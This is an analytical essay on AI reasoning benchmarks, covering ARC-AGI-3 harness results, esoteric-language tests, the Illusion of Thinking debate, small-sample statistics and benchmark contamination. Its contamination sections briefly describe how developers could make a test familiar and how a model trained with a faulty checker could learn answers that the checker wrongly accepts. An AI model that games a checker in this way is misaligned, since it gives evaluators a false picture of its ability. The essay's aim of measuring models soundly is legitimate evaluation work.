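Before release, the Foundation had researchers build more elaborate harnesses for three public games and then tried the harnesses on the full public set. One, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier actions. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

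The Foundation concludes from the jump on TR87 that the format of the grids wasn't what stopped the model, which seems right, at least for that game. It also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders know doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example only partly supports this, because TR87 wasn't among the three games that the researchers had worked on, and the harness succeeded almost perfectly there while failing completely on another unfamiliar game.

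By the summer, several harnesses had more or less solved the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100% from July 2026, at costs between $400 and about $3,000. The first of these systems has a coding agent write a Python model of each game, check it, and use the model to plan its moves. Zeng and colleagues used the same idea to reach about 99%.

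These results are weak evidence of how well a system would play unfamiliar games, since anyone can study the public ones. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% came from the semi-private games and the 100% from the public ones, so part of the difference is due to the public games being easier.

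### From 8% to nearly 100%

Official scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls 7.8% the previous record, though it also mentions a score of about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models.

OpenAI suspected that the test setup was holding its model back. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it kept the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model had got past the first in official tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. That is about three times the model's 13.3% on the public games and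 five times its 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so OpenAI's "tripled" probably refers to the public games, and the comparison with Opus 5's 30.2% isn't fair.

The Foundation now reports two scores. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its own developer's memory features, which for OpenAI's models are the two settings above. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, gives the scores of that model on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort:

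| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score rose substantially at each effort level when its reasoning was preserved, though the usual summary, a rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, compares scores from different levels. The bottom row suggests that hidden reasoning doesn't explain all of the gain. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Keeping the conversation itself, with its record of what the model has tried, may matter at least as much.

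Another odd result is that Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking into its visible replies, which that harness does carry forward.

Most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness therefore look like failures to keep track of what it had found out, because a model that can't infer a game's rules wouldn't reach 98% just by remembering more. The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember their earlier thoughts but had no notepad.

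With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. It wrote its notes on each game in a kind of algebra. For instance, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

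Newer models have since raised the Standard scores. These are the official results over time, with the December figures from Faisal's report on the results that the Foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
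| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A leak is possible because companies had been sending models to play the semi-private games since March, but the models' low scores until July don't suggest one. The contest is a useful check because its systems run offline on games that commercial models never receive. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses an openly available Qwen model that tests ideas in short bursts of actions and writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games.

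Such entries make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for high scores on ARC-AGI-3. The entries are less informative about general ability because their builders designed them for this kind of game.

### Is reasoning tied to knowledge?

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues argued that current models reason reliably about a subject only if their training covered it well enough and their answers can be checked, whereas people can reason well beyond what they know. On this view, models improved at mathematics, programming contests and ARC-AGI-2 because these subjects met both conditions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper repeated the argument in April and described even the latest models as having "limited ability to cover novel domains".

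Scores over the following months fitted this quite well. In July, Opus 5 solved 90% of the familiar grid puzzles and scored 30% on the unfamiliar games. Then Astra learned games that should have been new to it, using about half as many actions as a typical successful human player.

A defender of the claim could reply that Astra's undisclosed training data may have included practice on similar games. They could also reply that general knowledge of puzzles, grids and video games already counts as coverage, and that finishing a level provides the required check. But neither publication offers a way to measure coverage before a model takes the test. If any success can count afterwards as proof of coverage, the claim can't be used to predict results.

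The strong claim that models can't adapt efficiently to an unfamiliar environment now looks wrong for small games with fixed rules, unless heavy practice on similar games explains Astra's scores. The weaker claim that models do better where they know more is probably true, and those scores are little evidence for or against it. The same may be true of people, since the testers had years of experience with screens and games.

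ARC Prize partly concedes this point. Before release, its staff expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. But it now finds that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization".

It also writes that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", meaning a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are small, their rules never vary, and each has a definite goal, unlike most real work. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also manage the games in the Standard harness, where the best score is still 81.2%. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than discovering rules hidden by a designer.

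## Adding controls and reading the score

A model that scores far lower on an unfamiliar task than on a familiar one may be struggling with something other than the unfamiliarity. Rare notations are often hard to use even for someone who knows them, and nobody has yet had time to find the mistakes in a new test. A designer can control for the likeliest alternative explanations:

| What lowers the score | Control |
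|---|---|
| Harder notation | Compare with an equally awkward notation that the model knows well |
| Longer answers | Compare problems with equally long answers, and give partial credit |
| Awkward splitting into tokens | Respell the notation so that each symbol is one token |
| Output limits | Raise the limit, and count the answers that reach it |
| Missing tools | Run the test with and without them |
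| Unclear instructions | Have people solve some problems from the prompt alone |
| Faulty items | Solve every item with a program before testing any model |

Partial credit can change the apparent size of an effect. Thimmaiah and colleagues counted a program as correct only if the model predicted every variable. By that standard, replacing the operators with new symbols lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 20 percentage points on their long generated programs. The share of individual variables it got right fell by only 9 to 13 points, from about 95%.

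Tokens are harder to deal with. Tokenisers, the programs that split text for a model, give single tokens to common strings, so rare notation tends to break into more pieces. Zimmerman and colleagues measured characters per token in one correct answer for each of their invented-language rules, and found the fewest for rules whose output looks least like English. Reporting this figure shows the problem but doesn't remove it. Marinov and colleagues chose new symbols that are each a single token. Scores still fell by a median of 32 points, so splitting can't explain that drop.

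Output limits and missing tools can hide an ability completely. Sharma and Chopra capped each response in EsoLang-Bench at 32,000 tokens, and a model's reasoning usually counts towards such a cap. Claude Opus 4.6 later generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program to add two integers, so the solution alone could use much of the limit. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and conversation raised the model's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort.

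### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of problems in a common, simple language and 35% in a rare, awkward one. The raw gap is 60 points, but the languages differ in two ways. To separate them, the designer needs two more languages, one common but awkward and the other rare but simple. These are invented results:

| | Simple notation | Awkward notation |
|---|---|---|
| Common in training | 95% | 50% |
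| Rare in training | 80% | 35% |

Rarity lowers the score by 15 points in either column, and awkwardness lowers it by 45 points in either row. A designer who had tested only the top-left and bottom-right cells would have attributed the entire 60-point drop to rarity, which is four times its actual effect.

The effects of rarity and awkward notation may not simply add up. If the score on both extra languages had been 85%, rarity would lower the score by 10 points in simple notation and by 50 in awkward notation. Each property would lower the score a little alone and a lot in combination, so no single number would describe the effect of rarity.

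The top-right cell is the hardest to fill, because people rarely write much in an awkward language. A designer can fill it by training an open model on many programs in the awkward notation and testing it before and after. The notation stays the same, so any gain comes from exposure. In the FORM experiment, which was similar, training raised a small model's score from 0 to 97.7%, though the test tasks were very similar to its practice examples.

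### Are esoteric languages unfamiliar or just hard?

EsoLang-Bench fills only two of the four cells. The best models solved every problem in Python and at most 11.2% in any esoteric language. Critics objected that these languages are designed to be hard to reason in, and that many experienced programmers would do badly too. They suggested testing little-used languages meant for ordinary work, or inventing new ones with chosen properties.

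The paper gives the critics some support. It attributes the benchmark's difficulty for language models to scarcity and, "more importantly", to syntax that is "deliberately exotic by design".

In Appendix Q, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't push frontier models' scores down to single digits. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and discoveries such as AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. But these hard problems were in notations that the systems handle well, so they don't address the critics' point about easy problems in a hard notation. The perfect scores in Python had already shown that the benchmark's problems were easy.

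One of the examples counts against the reply. A Gemini-based agent attempted 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It settled 13 of them (1.9%), although the field has plenty of training data. It settled eight of the 13 by finding published solutions.

They also argue that models stay accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. But Rust is much more common than Brainfuck and much easier to write, so this comparison, like the one with Python, can't separate the effect of scarcity from that of difficulty. Older models' near-zero scores in Gleam and MoonBit, which are rare but designed to be easy, are better evidence that scarcity matters.

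Sharma and Chopra cite a test in which models judge whether a mathematical function is convex. Scores fell from about 1.0 to 0.2 as the functions went from 2 to 100 layers of composition. They contrast this gradual decline with the sudden drop to zero above their easy tier. However, EsoLang-Bench gives no credit for a nearly correct program, which can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. If a model gets each command right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of writing a 100-command program correctly. For a program of 1,884 commands, the length of Opus's failed handwritten attempt at addition, the chance is 15%. At 99% accuracy per command, those chances fall to 37% and practically zero.

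Appendix Q therefore doesn't answer the objection. Scarcity probably explains part of the gap, but the benchmark can't show how much.

In Appendix M.1, Sharma and Chopra consider whether tokenisation caused the score of zero in Whitespace. They report that current tokenisers have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, and that a correct program passes through them unchanged. They also told models to output only those three characters, but the models still added visible text.

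The first check shows that a model can in principle emit a valid program, but not that this is as easy as writing visible code, since a lossless tokeniser can still cut a program into awkward pieces. The appendix also covers only Whitespace. Brainfuck, which it leaves out, has long runs of repeated signs. Tokenisers often merge these into chunks of several characters, which makes the signs hard for a model to count.

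A simple control would be to let models write S, T and L for Whitespace's three invisible characters and have a program convert them. Sharma and Chopra print their Whitespace example similarly, with labels such as [TAB]. Brainfuck's eight commands could likewise become eight short words. If scores then rose sharply, the original spelling had been the obstacle.

The later agent test suggests that something similar would happen in Whitespace. GPT-5.4 went from solving 0 problems there to solving 80, with the same amount of Whitespace in its training data. The agents could also run their programs, so the gain can't all be attributed to spelling, but scarce training data alone clearly doesn't explain the original score of 0.

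### Changing one property at a time

Purpose-built languages make such comparisons easier. Li, Chen and Yu built a generator for robot-control languages with separate settings for nesting, expressions, punctuation and keywords. Their baseline has meaningless keywords, up to ten levels of nesting and moderately complex expressions. They changed one setting at a time and tested Mimo-V2-flash on 200 programs:

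| Change from the baseline | Programs with exactly the right structure |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0% |
| Ordinary keywords | 10.5% |
| Simpler expressions | 10.5% |
| More complex expressions | 4.0% |
| Nested round brackets, as in the language Lisp | 4.5% |
| No "else" branches | 15.0% |
| At most two levels of nesting | 39.0% |

Most of the difficulty evidently comes from the structure of the programs.

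This is close to what the critics proposed, but it has two gaps. First, a keyword such as "v_xkqm" is unfamiliar and probably also splits into several tokens, so the keyword setting changes two properties at once. Unrelated one-token words might fix this, but ordinary words with the wrong meanings wouldn't, because they would mislead the model. Second, changing settings one at a time can't reveal effects that appear only in combination, such as unfamiliar keywords that lower scores only in deeply nested programs. To find those, the designer has to cross the settings, as in the two-by-two table.

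None of the settings changes how much of the language was in a model's training data. The controlled experiment that Sharma and Chopra describe would vary that amount. The experiment is feasible with a small open model, but the result might not hold for a frontier model.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public argument in 2025 showed how much these controls matter. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. They wanted to avoid contaminated mathematics benchmarks and to check every move with a program. Two puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld. In the third, Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces at opposite ends of a row have to swap places by sliding and jumping. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may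 be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on small puzzles and fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively. Near that point the models began to reason less, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

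Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. Its most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases.

Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a puzzle with n discs needs roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs but not 13. That explains failures on the largest puzzles but not on eight discs, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged the mismatch and suggested that models stop before reaching the limit, citing an output which stated that the model would stop "to avoid making this too long".

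In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the collapse begins in smaller puzzles. With eight discs, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 40. This is a good reply to the claim that models merely stop early, because a wrong move is a mistake even if the model tends to avoid long answers.

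Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always got it right. The recursive solution is a standard textbook example, so this result shows that models know the method, whereas Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether models can carry it out.

Later experiments tested these explanations separately. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and restarted it from the resulting position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer didn't fully explain the failures.

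They then gave the model only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The large puzzle takes 197 crossings, but they follow a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is on the other side. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

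Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the original River Crossing failures to the impossible puzzles. That can't be the full explanation, because the models Apple tested already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't among those models and may have been better at the puzzle.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a better-controlled version of the Hanoi test. The researchers shuffled the disc labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked for only the first part of a ten-disc solution. They also supplied a rule for choosing each disc. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew.

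*LEAD* (2026) describes a further refinement for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, in which the model receives the best strategy and must write down each move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

Much of the collapse could come from small errors adding up. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles. If it made independent errors at a constant rate, that score would imply 99.3% accuracy per move, and it would solve about 81% of five-disc puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disc ones. Accumulated errors can't explain the whole collapse, since Claude sometimes made its first error earlier in a 12-disc puzzle than in a ten-disc one. These tests also predate the models of late 2026, so they can't show where today's models would fail.

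A model that fails after 40 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a very familiar puzzle, would probably also fail on an invented puzzle with a 200-move solution, and the designer of a novelty test might wrongly blame the new rules. Shojaee and colleagues come close to this mistake. They suggest that Claude could solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but not an 11-move River Crossing one because large River Crossing examples are scarce on the web. Such examples may be scarce, but River Crossing also requires the solver to check more constraints at each step.

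### What small samples allow

GPT-5.4's best result in EsoLang-Bench was 9 of 80 problems, or 11.25%. A different set of 80 similar problems would probably have produced a somewhat different score. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests, because the usual "plus or minus" formula often gives intervals that are far too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on simulated and real evaluations and also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail scores.

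For an observed rate p on n problems, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 of 80, this gives about 6% to 20%. For 0 of 80, it gives 0 to 4.6%, while the usual formula gives exactly 0 to 0, as if 80 failures had proved that success was impossible.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| 0 of 25 | 0 to 13% |
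| 0 of 80 | 0 to 4.6% |
| 9 of 80 | 6 to 20% |
| 80 of 80 | 95 to 100% |

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran ten trials for each puzzle size, so even if the model failed all ten, its true success rate could still be over a quarter. That is enough to distinguish near-certain success from frequent failure, but not to find the exact size at which the model stops solving the puzzle reliably.

An interval for the whole test can also hide differences between easy and harder problems. GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 80 problems, or 11%, and all nine were among the 20 easy ones. Separate intervals, 26 to 66% for the easy problems and 0 to 6% for the other 60, describe this result much better than the overall score does.

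The calculation treats the problems as a random sample from a larger set, which is reasonable when a generator draws them at random. Sharma and Chopra wrote their 80 problems by hand, so the interval accounts for chance variation but not for their choice of which problems to include.

### Repeated attempts and close variants

Running the same problems again measures a different kind of uncertainty, the randomness in the models' own answers. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran their reasoning models three times, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 5.2 points and usually below 2, too small to account for the large drops after the operator swap. But three runs on 162 programs give less information about how the models would do on other programs than one run on 486 different programs would.

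Repeated attempts can also test whether a model that scores zero really has almost no chance of success. Sharma and Chopra gave each model eight attempts at every problem, with more randomness than in the main test, and no model solved a medium or harder problem in any language. Eight failures on one problem are weak evidence, since a model with a 31% chance of success would fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Eight failures on each of 60 problems are much stronger evidence.

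Evaluators summarise repeated attempts in two ways. The pass@k score counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while the pass^k score counts it only if all k succeed. With four attempts, a model that solves a problem half the time has a 94% chance of passing under pass@k and a 6% chance under pass^k.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated attempts with variants. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 sets of four closely related versions. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% when a set counted only if the model got every version right on every run.

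A set has four versions, each run four times, so completing it requires 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would complete 61% of the sets. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in questions that the models get wrong repeatedly.

The benchmark can't be used to estimate how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues gave five models four attempts at each seed question and kept only the questions that drew at least one wrong answer. Even if every model had just a 2% chance of a random error on each attempt at an easy question, about a third of easy questions would pass this filter.

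These questions test reliability on elementary tasks, but the method also suits novelty tests. The designer of an invented puzzle can mirror the grid, relabel the pieces and change the numbers without changing the rules. A model that solves the original and all three variants has probably found the rules, but if it solves only one version, it may have been lucky. Opus 4.7, for example, beat the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game with a false theory of how the game worked.

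### What a pass or a failure supports

A pass shows that a particular model, with particular tools and instructions, can solve problems of this kind. If the answer is long and exact and could not have leaked, a single success shows that the model can sometimes solve them. Estimating how often it succeeds requires a proper sample, and showing that it succeeds reliably requires repeated attempts. A pass doesn't show that the model devised a new method, since it may have translated the problem into a notation it already knew.

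A failure shows only that the model didn't produce the answer in this setup. To attribute the failure to unfamiliarity, a designer needs a high score on the same problems in a familiar notation, and evidence that the new notation is no harder for a model that knows it well. The failure should also persist when the model has more room to answer, clearer instructions and items that somebody has solved. Whether it should persist with tools depends on the claim. GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 80 Befunge-98 problems with five revisions and no other tools, which suggests that it solves very roughly a tenth of such problems under those conditions. This doesn't show that it can't learn Befunge-98, and it solved all 80 when it had an interpreter and Python.

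## Keeping a benchmark new after release

A benchmark that is new to every model at release can stop being new to most of them a year later. Its questions or answers may spread, or developers may train their models on similar questions.

### How questions and answers spread

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forum posts and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may still train on a copy. A model can also learn the questions by training on text from an older model that had learned them.

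Testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the developer's servers, even if the benchmark's designer never published them. The designer usually keeps the answers, but for many puzzles this offers little protection. If a program can check solutions, the developer can have a model attempt each puzzle many times and keep the solutions that pass. A contract can forbid this, but the designer would have trouble detecting a breach.

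A model with web search can look up answers during the test, including answers posted after its training cut-off. Freshly generated puzzles avoid this problem, which fits the finding that web search barely helped on BeyondBench. If the questions are fixed and published, the evaluator has to turn search off or check which pages the model opened.

Public discussion can reveal how to solve a benchmark's problems even if no questions leak. For example, anyone can now read that the best coding agents wrote Brainfuck by generating it from Python. Since helper code helped weaker agents far more than written advice did, a public code library may spoil a test more than a public description of the method.

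### Training on generated lookalikes

Developers can make a benchmark familiar without having any of its private questions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop with four steps:

1. Generate tasks. A model or a program writes new puzzles of the kind expected in the test.
2. Solve them. A model attempts each puzzle, usually several times, and writes out its reasoning.
3. Verify the solutions. A program checks the answers and discards the failed attempts.
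4. Train on the successful reasoning. The improved model then starts the loop again, often with harder puzzles.

The loop can start with a weak model. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With eight attempts per puzzle, it solves 57% of the puzzles at least once, so given 100,000 puzzles, it produces worked solutions to about 57,000 without anyone having to write them by hand.

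Designers often publish a generator and a checker so that others can reproduce their results. This gives developers the first and third steps.

Developers can also move training closer to a test without generating any data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier to predict these scores, and uses it to choose pretraining data from a far larger pool. Even the top-ranked documents had similarities of only about 0.5 to the questions, so a filter for copied questions would probably let most of them through.

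### Public generators and what practice transfers to

Several research groups have released puzzle generators specifically for training models. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present more than 100 generators with adjustable difficulty and automatic checkers. They argue that training on freshly generated instances eliminates concerns about memorisation, but models trained this way still become familiar with the puzzle families.

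To measure transfer, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on several tasks from one category and tested it on a task they had left out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Category | Before training | After training on other tasks in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 |

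Each figure comes from three runs on 50 problems, so the gain in games amounts to about five correct answers.

Transfer between categories was sometimes much larger. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 24% to 53% and the geometry score from 1% to 23%. But training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC-style grid puzzles from 6.5% to about 4%. On outside tests, training on mathematical tasks raised Qwen's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 9.7 points and its GSM8K score by 0.5 points, the latter within the margin of error.

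Some of these gains may come from models learning how to format their answers. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded correct formatting separately and found that models learned it almost immediately. The published scores count only correct answers, but a checker may mark a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) make a clearer comparison in *SynLogic*. They collected 35 kinds of logic task, many of them from the benchmarks they used for testing, and wrote their own generators for 33. They checked that no training question was identical to a test question. They then trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other on mathematics, code and SynLogic puzzles.

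| Benchmark | Without SynLogic | With SynLogic | Source of SynLogic tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (hard reasoning tasks) | 18.5 | 28.6 | Yes |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6 | 65.0 | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.5 | 40.7 | No |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 | No |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.2 | 57.5 | No |

The model gained 6 to 10 points on the benchmarks that supplied training tasks, but only 1 to 2 points on the others, which could be due to chance. These results seem to show shallow generalisation, since the model improved mostly on familiar problem families, although Liu and colleagues take them as strong evidence of generalisation. Practising the kinds of task in KOR-Bench improved the model's score on it, even though Ma and colleagues designed the benchmark to separate reasoning from prior knowledge.

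*Enigmata* (2025) describes 36 puzzle tasks, 30 of them with generators, and a training method much like the four-step loop. DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight solutions for each puzzle, and the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a correct one, then used reward-based training. The model scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 17.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The training also included the public ARC-AGI tasks, so this result shows how much practice on similar tasks can raise a model's score.

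Other researchers now use Enigmata's families for both training and testing. *SAT-RL* (2026) reports scores on 1,901 Enigmata puzzles, while *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 161,213 for training and 998 for testing. A score on these families is evidence of generalisation only if the model hasn't trained on them, and readers can't tell that from the score alone. *KORGym* (2025) and *AutoLogi* (2025) also supply puzzles for both training and testing.

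Sharing a generator also spreads its mistakes. The population-based training study found that two of Enigmata's checkers accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, and that the crosswords contained made-up filler letters. A model trained with a faulty checker could learn to give the answers that checker accepts, then score too highly on a test with the same fault.

### Training on the test task

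Before these puzzle collections appeared, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the broader practice of using knowledge of a test to choose training data, which they call training on the test task. They consider this practice acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions, but it can make comparisons between models misleading.

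They tested 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, cₑ is the point where scores rise above guessing, r is the score from guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

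The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests. Giving this training only to older models produced a similar gap between them and models without it, which supports the explanation that the newer models' advantage came from more practice.

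Another experiment makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer. The newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed those answers as multiple-choice options, so the advantage came from the format.

These results don't show that the newer models had learned nothing else, because hundreds of thousands of practice problems could erase a real difference in skill as well as one in familiarity. The models are also several years old.

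*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the idea to reasoning models. In its method, a model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reportedly scored 27 points higher on average than the original model, but this lead almost disappeared after the training. Versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept an advantage. The 27-point figure comes from scores in the models' own papers, so differences in test setup may explain part of the gap.

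Equal practice is a sensible way to compare models on a familiar kind of task, but it doesn't work for a test of novelty because it makes the task familiar to every model.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines which benchmarks become saturated, meaning they stop distinguishing the best models. The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 documents by leading developers, added other widely cited ones, and selected 60 that were text-based and had usable leaderboards. Only four of the 60 had private test sets.

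For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, in relation to the expected noise. With n questions, their index S is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n], R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, S = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means that the scores are too close to tell the models apart. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the two scores are 90% and 85%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high. The usual error formula, which divides by n rather than √n, would give 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Switching to the usual formula changed the benchmarks' ranking little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

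The study rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. It concludes that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but with only four private benchmarks, the sample is too small to rule out a large benefit. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate would run from 15% to 85%. The study also compares benchmarks at one point in time, so it can't directly measure how fast either kind saturates.

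Saturation is weak evidence of contamination. The best models may all have mastered the skill, or mistakes in the answer key may keep them all just below 100%. Five models that all score near zero would also produce a high index, a pattern Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Contamination can lower the index if only one developer trained on the questions and its model scores well above the others. To detect contamination, researchers need a matched set of new questions, such as GSM1k.

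### What each defence protects

Most defences keep the items new and do little for the family.

| Defence | Keeps items new? | Keeps the family new? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | Until it leaks | Only if public examples are different | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Fresh seeds | Yes, if there are enough possible instances | No | Difficulty may vary between rounds |
| Fresh grammars | Yes, and the language too | No, because standard parsing methods still work | Large grammars test stamina as well |
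| New families each round | Yes | Until developers prepare for them | A lot of design and human testing |
| Encrypted files | From simple web crawlers | No | Anyone with the key can copy the questions |
| Marked files | If developers filter out the mark | No | Copies may lose the mark |
| Late release | Until release | Until release, if the method is also secret | Nobody can reproduce the results meanwhile |
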